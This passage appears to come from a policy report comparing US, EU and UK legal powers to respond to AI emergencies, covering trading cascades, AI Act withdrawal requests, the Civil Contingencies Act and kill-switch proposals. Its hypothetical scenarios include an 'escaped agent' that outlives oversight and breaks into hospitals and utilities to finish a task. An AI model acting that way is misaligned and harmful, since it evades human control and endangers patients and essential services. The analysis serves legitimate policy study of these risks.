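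The 2008 ban on short selling is the best-known use of the power, but not an encouraging one. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. On 18 September 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC banned short sales of almost 800 financial companies' shares. It extended the ban after the first ten business days, and the ban ended on 8 October.

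Financial shares jumped on the first day of the 2008 US short-selling ban, but the government had also announced a plan to buy banks' bad assets, so it is hard to say how much the ban contributed. Economists have since found clearer evidence of harm. Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang (2013) compared banned shares with similar ones and found that shares in the larger companies became more expensive to trade and more volatile. Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano (2013) found that bans in 30 countries made trading harder and mostly failed to support prices, with the United States a possible exception. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman at the time, said at the end of 2008 that the costs seemed to outweigh the benefits.

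The crash of 6 May 2010 was over before anyone could have used emergency powers. At 2:32 pm a fund began selling about $4 billion of stock-index futures through a program that based its pace on trading volume, regardless of price. Other traders' programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. At 2:45 an automatic rule on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover. Many shares kept falling for a few minutes, and some traded at a penny. By about 3:00 most were back near their earlier prices.

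Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 flash crash. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that had contributed to it. If the SEC had needed to establish the cause before acting, it would have waited years.

### The trading cascade, minute by minute

Suppose the false report in the fourth incident appears at 2:00 pm and claims that a large bank has failed.

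- At 2:00 the funds' AI systems read the report and start selling. Within two minutes exchanges are pausing individual shares.
- At 2:06 the S&P 500 is down 7%. The exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes, and stock-index futures stop too. Bonds keep trading, because dealers buy and sell most of them directly and no market-wide halt applies.
- At 2:10 the bank denies the report. Officials from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC are by now talking to one another, as members of a working group that President Reagan set up after the 1987 crash.
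- At 2:21 share trading resumes. Prices may recover at once. In April 2013 hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and share prices fell and recovered within minutes.
- If the systems instead treat the fall itself as a reason to sell, the index might reach 13% at 2:30, which brings another 15-minute halt, and 20% at 2:55. The exchanges then close for the day.

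No official has signed anything yet, and the SEC has until 9:30 the next morning to decide whether the usual rules are enough. If they aren't, it can issue an emergency order that night, citing only the price falls. It could tell brokers to refuse automated orders from the funds that sold the most, or require a person to approve large sales. It could also ask the exchanges to stay closed, as in 2001, or order them to if the President did not object.

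The CFTC would have to be careful about raising margins on futures, because that would make funds that were short of cash sell even more. Limits on new positions would be safer. The Federal Reserve could lend to banks under its ordinary powers and set up a broader program if dealers ran short of money.

Government bonds are the weak point in these powers. Section 12(k) doesn't cover "exempted securities", a category that includes Treasury bonds, so the SEC couldn't suspend trading in them. The CFTC could act on Treasury futures, but the bonds would go on trading. Treasury bonds can also swing suddenly, as on 15 October 2014, when the ten-year yield plunged and rebounded within about twelve minutes with no important news to explain it. The Federal Reserve can buy Treasury bonds to steady prices, as it did on a huge scale in March 2020, but that doesn't stop anyone from selling.

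Regulators would have little need for emergency powers if only one firm's system failed. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. SEC rules already required brokers like Knight to have controls that could block such orders, and the SEC later fined the firm $12 million because its controls were inadequate.

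### The model that many firms share

The harder problem would come the next morning, because the funds' systems rely on the same few models and may react the same way to the next false report unless something changes. The developer could perhaps fix this for every fund at once, but neither the SEC nor the CFTC can order it to. The SEC's emergency orders apply to matters that it or an exchange regulates, and the CFTC's are directed to exchanges. Neither agency normally regulates a company that supplies a general-purpose model, and no other federal official has a clear power to make such a company change its model.

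The SEC might argue that a developer whose model recommends trades for a fee is an investment adviser and so subject to the securities laws. The argument could work against a company that sells a model built for trading. It is much weaker against the developer of a general-purpose model, who could say that a fund's own software turned the model's answers into advice. The Supreme Court also held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that a publisher of impersonal investment newsletters didn't have to register as an adviser.

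Regulators could get much of the same effect by ordering the firms they do supervise to stop using the model, but they would need to know which firms use it. After the 2010 crash, the SEC required exchanges and brokers to build a database of share and option orders, but it records who placed each order, not which model chose it. Disconnecting many firms at once could also set off the selling that officials wanted to prevent, if firms closed positions that nobody was left to manage. A rushed fix by the developer carries a similar risk, because it would change the model's behaviour for every fund at the same time.

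Officials have warned of this danger repeatedly since 2025. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, warned about reliance on a few critical AI providers. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Board also acknowledged that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks and that correlations between markets were particularly hard to monitor.

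In November 2026 Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten market liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee also looked at what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Four days after Hall, Barr raised the same worry about herding. Market participants may be more worried about other risks, however. Of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report, 87% named AI as a risk, but CNA's account of their concerns mentions cyberattacks, AI companies' financing and falling share prices.

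The remedies have mostly been requests. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, asked governments to support the safe release of AI models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also told financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms or a shared technology at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). By November he wanted international testing of models before and after release, with China taking part (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Testing could find a tendency to panic before thousands of trading systems inherited it, but it would not give anyone the authority to correct a model already in use.

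The Financial Stability Board's October 2026 guidance makes financial firms responsible for managing their use of AI. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) describes recommendations on board oversight and on managing AI from adoption to retirement. Competing funds could follow all of these recommendations and still choose the same model, since a careful buyer would probably pick whichever model tested best.

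British law comes closer to filling the gap. Since January 2025, UK financial regulators have been able to supervise technology companies that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system, and direct them to act or to stop doing something. If the Treasury had designated a model's developer before the cascade, the Bank of England could probably order the developer to change the service it supplies to British firms. The US has only a distant equivalent, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which lets bank regulators examine companies that do work such as bookkeeping for banks. It would not help with a model that hedge funds use.

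## EU powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a developer to take an AI model off the European market. No US official clearly has the authority to do this. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore such a request. By early December it had sent developers two rounds of questions, but it does not appear to have asked anyone to withdraw a model.

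### Models and systems

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the AI systems built on them, such as chatbots or programs that schedule hospital staff. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be used in many different products. The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. If a Spanish company sells a legal assistant that runs on OpenAI's model, the Spanish authority supervises the assistant, while the AI Office supervises the model and OpenAI's own chatbot. National authorities still supervise systems that control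 critical infrastructure, even when one company made both the system and the model.

All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The risks include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

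### From an alert to a withdrawal

| Step | Legal test | What follows | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert by the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel, a group of independent experts, has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk | The Commission may use the powers below | Not applicable |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess whether the developer is complying | The developer must supply documents and answers | Fine |
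| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | The developer must give access to the model | Fine |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The developer must comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Fine |

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order, and it can act without an alert. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a request to withdraw the model has no such condition. On a literal reading, the Commission would need less evidence to have a model withdrawn than to have its risks reduced. A court would probably close much of that gap, because EU law requires officials to choose the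 least burdensome measure that works, so the Commission would have to explain why better safeguards were not enough.

A "request" under Article 93 is weaker than an order. The Commission can't switch off the developer's servers or make a cloud company do it. If the developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum fine is about eleven days' sales, and it might prefer to pay if the model earns enough. Article 101 doesn't provide for daily penalties, although the Commission could presumably bring a new case if the developer still didn't comply.

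The amending law gave the AI Office a stronger enforcement power over AI systems. It can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that the company ignores a corrective order. At the maximum rate, the payments would reach the same 3% of annual turnover after 219 days and keep growing.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under a 2019 regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state its reasons and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 more days before imposing a fine. The developer can also sue in the EU's courts, but this doesn't suspend a measure unless a judge agrees.

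### Interim measures

The implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August, sets out how the Commission conducts evaluations and proceedings. It also lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission can then order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that an infringement looks likely at first sight.

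A developer would have a good argument that the Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly allows them, but the AI Act doesn't mention them and only lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements" and safeguards for its procedures. The Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases. But in those cases the Commission could already order a company to end an infringement. Under the AI Act, its final power over a model is only to "request" a withdrawal, and it would be odd for its temporary power to be stronger than that.

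The developer would still have to obey until a court intervened, because EU decisions count as valid until a court annuls them. The penalty for disobeying is less clear, because Article 101 lists failure to comply with an Article 93 measure as a ground for fines but does not mention interim measures. The Commission would have to either treat the order as an Article 93 request or fine the developer for the underlying infringement.

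### How fast a withdrawal could come

The Commission has moved quickly under the Digital Services Act. On 22 April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to suspend a feature that paid users to watch videos, and gave the company two days to respond. TikTok suspended the feature on the second day. The Commission has been slower in competition cases, taking almost four months in 2019 to impose interim measures on the chipmaker Broadcom.

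A dangerous model would probably fall between these cases. The Commission could read the TikTok feature's terms, but it would have to test a model to establish what it can do. The implementing regulation lets the Commission demand the model weights, the same access as the developer's employees, and an end to any logging that would reveal its tests. Running those tests takes skilled people, and the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

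An interim order within a week seems possible if officials already had strong evidence, perhaps from another government's testers. The ordinary route would take months. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first information requests in late August and was still analysing the answers on 9 November.

### What the Commission has used so far

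Before August, the Commission depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI gave it access to a new model. Anthropic had not done the same for Mythos when a spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Both companies also told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the news became public, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

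The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, since Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some requests asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

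The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests about models, so a developer that ignored the letter because of its title would risk a fine.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said investigations were a possible next step. In an open letter, several AI safety groups urged EU leaders to support evaluations, removal from the market and fines (Uuk, 2026).

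The Commission may have less power over unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves a gap for models like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. A withdrawal would have had no effect in that case, because OpenAI had never put the research model on the market.

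### National powers over risky systems

When a national authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days or a shorter period set by the authority. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country.

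The authority must then notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none objects, every member state must take similar action. If one does, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. For practices that the Act prohibits, such as using systems that manipulate people into harming themselves, the limits are 30 and 60 days.

Authorities currently have limited grounds for using the Article 79 procedure. The detailed duties for high-risk systems, in areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, do not start until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a dangerous system may not be breaking any rule that an authority could cite. The AI Office has the same problem, since it has the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises. If a national authority asks the AI Office to deal with one of those systems, the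 Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

### The refusing developer

In the first test incident, the American developer also sells access in Europe, so the Act applies to it. A frontier model would almost certainly count as having systemic risk, and a developer that kept selling it after credible warnings could be accused of failing to reduce that risk. The EU is therefore in a much better position than Washington. The Commission could test the model itself, hear the developer's objections and ask for a withdrawal, or issue an interim order if attacks seemed imminent.

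The withdrawal would apply only within the EU. The developer could block European customers by location and billing address, which is easier than checking citizenship, and keep offering the model elsewhere. As with an American ban on a foreign service, attackers could get around the block with a virtual private network, so the withdrawal would mainly affect honest customers, possibly including the engineers defending European waterworks. Asking the developer to block particular accounts, or to have the model refuse questions about water control systems everywhere, might protect more people, but the developer could more easily contest any demand about its conduct outside the EU.

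### The foreign open-weight model

The Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It therefore applies to developers in China and California alike. It can also cover models that are given away, because the definition of market supply in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes free distribution in the course of a commercial activity.

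The Commission might struggle to identify an infringement. The provider of an open-weight model below the systemic-risk threshold has few duties beyond those on copyright and training data, and a breach of those would not show whether the model helps criminals. Providers of older models might not have to comply yet. Enforcement against models released before August 2025 begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

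The Act defines "recall" for AI systems, as any measure aimed at returning the system to its developer, taking it out of service or disabling it, but doesn't define it for models. A developer can't do any of these things to weights that others have already downloaded, but it could remove the file from its own page and warn the users it knows about. It may also be unable to cancel the licence, since Apache 2.0, a common licence for open-weight models, is irrevocable. A recall would therefore mostly prevent new downloads from official sources.

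If the developer ignored the Commission, collecting a fine would depend on whether it had money in Europe, because EU fines are enforceable in the member states but not in China or the United States. A large American company has European customers, offices and bank accounts, while a small laboratory that only publishes model files may have none.

If a foreign developer runs a website where people use its model, officials can also have internet companies restrict access to the site. The 2019 product safety regulation allows this when there is no other way to remove a serious risk, and the AI Office now has this power over the systems it supervises. The power applies to products, and the AI Act extends it to AI systems but not to models, so it probably wouldn't cover a page that only offers weights for download.

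### The Digital Services Act's crisis mechanism

If the Commission cannot reach a model's developer, it can act through large platforms instead. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act applies in a crisis, which it defines as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If the board of national digital regulators recommends it, the Commission can require the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to limit that contribution. The decision lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it for up to three more.

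The Commission does not seem to have used Article 36, which lawmakers added after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it regularly uses the law's ordinary powers. On 2 December 2026, for example, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about apps that make fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

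In a crisis, the Commission could require the same companies to act. Apple and Google might remove the foreign developer's app, and Google Search might stop listing pages that offer the weights. But the platforms would choose the measures, so an app store could decide that a warning label was enough. Hugging Face, where many people would get the weights, is not on the Commission's list of very large platforms.

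The mechanism could apply directly to a chatbot if the Commission designated the chatbot as a very large search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU. If ChatGPT were designated, OpenAI would still decide how to reduce the threat, and could offer stricter filters instead of withdrawing the model.

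## The UK Civil Contingencies Act: what counts as an emergency and who must respond

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary law on almost any subject in an emergency. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat's official guide, *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, explains that the fuel crisis and floods of 2000 and the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 led the government to replace its older emergency laws. Part 1 of the Act requires local bodies to prepare for emergencies, and Part 2 contains the emergency powers.

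### What counts as an emergency

UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2004) defines an emergency as any of three things:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare;
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment, through contamination or the loss of plant or animal life;
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom.

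An event threatens human welfare only if it causes, or may cause, at least one harm on a closed list. The list Torbay Council publishes for its residents has eight: death, illness or injury, homelessness, property damage, and disruption of communications, transport, health services or the supply of essentials (money, food, water, energy and fuel). Ministers can add disruption of other supplies or services to the list if both Houses of Parliament approve.

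Under Part 1 of the Act, the threatened damage need only affect "a place" in the United Kingdom, so a flood in one town can qualify. Under Part 2, it must affect the whole country, one of its four nations or an English region. Under both parts, the event itself can happen abroad.

The welfare test ignores the cause, so the word "natural", which limits major disasters under the US Stafford Act, is no obstacle here. If the six test incidents happened in Britain, the list would give these results:

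| Test incident | Harm on the list | Emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses to withdraw a model that helps attacks on water systems | Disruption of water supply, illness | Yes, if a serious attack is a real prospect |
| Escaped agent | Disruption of health services, water or energy | Yes, if the intrusions threaten those services; extortion alone would not count |
| Criminals using a foreign open-weight model | Depends on which companies they attack | Often not |
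| Trading cascade | Disruption of a supply of money | Only if people or firms can't get or move their money |
| Grid close to failing | Disruption of energy supply | Yes, with or without an attacker |
| Failure of the hospitals' AI product | Disruption of health services | Yes |

The list does not include economic loss as such. Miller's *Cyber security* describes two attacks on British companies. One halted online orders at the retailer Marks & Spencer for weeks, and the other closed the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover's factories for over a month. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers, yet car production isn't on the list. Lawyers could argue that wiped computers are damaged property, but English law has generally been reluctant to treat information as property.

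A more recent attack came close to being an emergency under the Act. On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to its online services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham later said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, although IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has published no forensic finding. Payments continued. If they had stopped, the attack would have disrupted the supply of money to millions of people, and the Act would not have required proof that AI was involved.

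The category for war and terrorism would rarely apply to an AI system acting by itself. The Act takes its definition of terrorism from the Terrorism Act 2000, which requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. An agent that breaks into hospitals to finish a task has no such cause.

### Who must prepare

The bodies with duties under Part 1 of the Act fall into two main categories, listed in Schedule 1. Category 1 responders include councils, the police, fire and ambulance services, and many NHS bodies. They must assess the risk of emergencies, keep plans for dealing with them and for continuing their own work, and warn the public. Category 2 responders include electricity, gas, water, rail and telephone companies. Their duties are lighter, mainly to cooperate and share information when Category 1 responders ask.

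Neither category covers AI developers or cloud providers. The entry for telephone companies extends to networks that carry data, so it covers mobile operators but not companies that only store or process data. In the hospital incident, each NHS trust would need a plan for losing its AI product, but the vendor would have no duty under the Act to share what it knew about the fault.

Ministers can add responders by order if both Houses agree, so they wouldn't need a new Act to include large data centres. Changes to the lists have mostly followed reorganisations of public bodies. In 2022, for example, the new boards that plan local NHS care became Category 1 responders.

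Part 1 also lets a minister order Category 1 responders to carry out their functions to prevent or deal with an emergency. If there is no time for a formal order, the minister can issue a written direction lasting up to 21 days. A minister could use this power to send police officers to a data center, but it would give them no new authority over the company inside.

### Emergency regulations

Under Part 2 of the Act, the King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice. If arranging this would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or the Commissioners of the Treasury can make them instead.

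In section 21, which was in force in July 2026, the UK Parliament set three conditions:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. New provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it.
3. The need is urgent.

Ministers must also be satisfied that the regulations contain only appropriate measures and are compatible with human rights. The Act requires the regulations' effect to be "in due proportion" to the part of the emergency they address.

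The necessity condition allows emergency regulations to duplicate an existing power if relying on that power would risk serious delay, if it might not be effective enough, or if nobody can establish in time whether it applies. The third ground suits AI incidents well because many older laws have never been applied to them.

Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do. They can prohibit activities, confiscate or destroy property with or without compensation, and suspend other laws. They cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes, or amend Part 2 itself or the Human Rights Act. The maximum penalty for breaking them is three months in prison and a fine.

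The regulations must provide for a coordinator in each affected region or nation, who helps the various bodies work together and takes directions from ministers. Regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. They lapse sooner unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them, and Parliament can also amend or cancel them. Because they count as secondary legislation under the Human Rights Act, a court can strike them down.

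### Why Part 2 has never been used

No government appears to have made regulations under Part 2. Earlier governments used its predecessor, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, twelve times, mostly because of strikes. The last time was during the energy crisis of 1973–74. Since then, more specific laws have covered most crises. For instance, ministers can ration fuel under the Energy Act 1976 without having to meet Part 2's conditions.

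COVID-19 threatened lives and health services in every region. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who managed government business in the Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the government had known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency under the Act, and that a court might strike down regulations made on that basis. His reading is doubtful, because the definition does not require an emergency to be a surprise. The necessity condition gave ministers a better reason not to use the Act, since they could already restrict people's movements under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction.

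The choice also gave ministers more freedom. They made the first lockdown regulations for England under the 1984 Act on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May. Part 2 would have required Parliament to vote within days and ministers to make new regulations every month. Critics in Parliament and the legal profession argued that the government could have used Part 2 at least until it had a better alternative.

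An AI crisis would differ in that no specific British law lets ministers withdraw a model. But a developer could still repeat Rees-Mogg's argument. MPs, peers and a select committee all asked for shutdown powers during 2026, so a court might ask why a danger Parliament had debated for months was suddenly urgent. The government's best answer would be that a general risk had become a specific attack.

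### Ordering a shutdown in Britain

If the escaped agent were running in a British data center and the firm leasing the servers refused to act, ministers could make regulations the same day ordering the data center to switch off the machines, including their backup power, and network companies to disconnect them. The regulations could also let police officers enter with engineers and shut the machines down themselves, which matters more than the modest penalties for disobeying. No American official has an equivalent power unless the agent is attacking the grid.

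The main legal risk is that a court would find the action unnecessary or disproportionate. It would ask why the police could not have used a search warrant or the government sought an injunction, since either can take only hours. Closing a whole building would be hard to defend if it also stored a hospital's records. An order naming particular servers would be much safer, if investigators knew which ones the agent was using.

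A British developer that refused to withdraw its model would have more grounds to challenge emergency regulations. Ministers would have to decide that an emergency was at least about to occur, on evidence the company disputed. They could argue that the model's continued sale is a "situation" that threatens serious damage, so the emergency is already happening. That reading fits the Act's wording, but it would make any dangerous product an emergency for as long as it stayed on sale, and a judge would probably want evidence of a planned attack. Regulations would also be a poor way to ban a model permanently, since each monthly renewal would weaken the claim of urgency.

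An emergency caused by a model run from abroad could meet the Act's definition, but enforcing regulations against the model would be difficult. Regulations could require British internet providers to block the service and British companies to stop using it, and could bind the developer's staff and offices in the UK. They could not make engineers in California turn off a server in Virginia. Attackers could get around the block, as they could if a model were withdrawn from the EU market, while the water company's security team would lose access to the model.

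### Powers over networks

Ministers already have some powers of direction that don't depend on an emergency. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a Secretary of State can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or communications service if the minister has reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary for national security or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health. The company gets a chance to object afterwards.

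This trigger is far easier to meet than the "threat of war" that American law requires before a President can close cables. But the power is hard to use against an AI developer, which isn't a communications provider merely because it sends its answers over other companies' networks. Ministers could restrict the internet provider that serves the escaped agent's data center, but that would limit an innocent company's business to reach one of its customers.

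A 2021 amendment lets ministers tell telecoms companies how they may use products from suppliers that the government has designated as security risks. In October 2022, ministers directed 35 companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers could use the same power to keep a risky AI product out of phone networks, but not out of hospitals or waterworks.

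### The cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend this kind of control to other essential services. It was introduced on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill would update 2018 regulations that cover sectors such as energy, transport, water and health. It had not become law by 1 December 2026, when 10 Downing Street promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* to pass it and to table another amendment that would commit the government to reviewing whether its own services should be covered.

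As introduced, the bill would let the Secretary of State direct regulated organisations to deal with cyber threats to national security. It would regulate stand-alone data centers with a capacity of at least one megawatt, and data centers that serve only their owner if they have a capacity of at least ten megawatts. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* adds that the rules would apply to foreign operators if they deliver the service in the United Kingdom. A direction to a data center is therefore the bill's most promising way to reach the escaped agent, although the government would have to argue that unattended software threatens national security.

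Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026) reports that the government proposed in August to give essential services binding directions about risky suppliers, possibly including a ban on buying from them. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* quotes Lord Holmes, a peer who has tabled many amendments, describing a "parallel high-risk vendor regime" that could also force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance. Ministers might use these powers to make water companies stop using a dangerous model, but this would not stop attackers from using it.

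Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled a separate clause on AI incidents on 19 October, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation. According to Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example in late November, the minister said he might have to write to her.

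Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause gives ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. The developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier. Smith worries that this would delay British access to models that defenders need, and cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Even on her reading, the clause is about finding out what went wrong, and neither account mentions a power to shut a model down.

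### Proposals for a last-resort power

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed such a power in May 2026 as an amendment to the same bill. It would have let the Secretary of State turn off data centers or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs from several parties supported it and that the government did not. Data centers would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. Ministers would have given them as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged a decision in the High Court.

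Part 2 arguably already gives the government the legal power to shut down AI systems, although Andrea Miotti of Control AI, the campaign group behind Sobel's amendment, argued that Britain isn't sovereign over AI "if it can't pull the plug". The amendment would mainly have added preparation. Its equipment and drills would have answered Colgan and colleagues' complaint that shutdown proposals neglect the practical steps, at least for machines in Britain.

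Peers took up the idea in the Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed letting the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. Ministers replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". They argued that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. This objection is strong when the model runs in another country, but much weaker when an agent runs in a British data center, where someone could turn it off.

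In November, a Commons committee went further and proposed a new regulator that could pause dangerous training and testing, block a model's release and suspend services whose risks nobody can control, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed the lack of powers to halt unsafe development and deployment among ten weaknesses in current safeguards. The government's AI Security Institute currently tests models only with their developers' consent. The committee wants legislation in the next parliamentary session.

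## How courts have treated emergency measures against AI companies

A company that thinks an emergency order is unlawful can ask a court to stop it. Anthropic did so in March 2026, after the Pentagon excluded it from military work. One American court ruled for the company and another for the government. No British or EU court seems to have ruled on an emergency measure against an AI developer. American arguments about such orders usually start from Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills.

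### The steel seizure

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before their workers were due to strike. Truman did not rely on any statute. He argued that a steel shortage would endanger American troops and that the Constitution let him prevent one. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*.

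Congress had considered letting Presidents seize plants to stop strikes when it rewrote labour law in 1947, and had decided against it. That mattered to Justice Robert Jackson, whose separate opinion sorted presidential actions into three categories. Courts still use them:

1. When Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
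3. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on what the Constitution gives him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. A presidential order to switch off an American model without statutory authority would probably fall in the zone of twilight for now, because Congress has left the shutdown bills in committee without rejecting them. During an ongoing attack on hospitals, a judge might let a short order like that stand. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which makes its own procedure exclusive, the same order would go against the will of Congress and be much harder to defend.

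### Tariffs and TikTok

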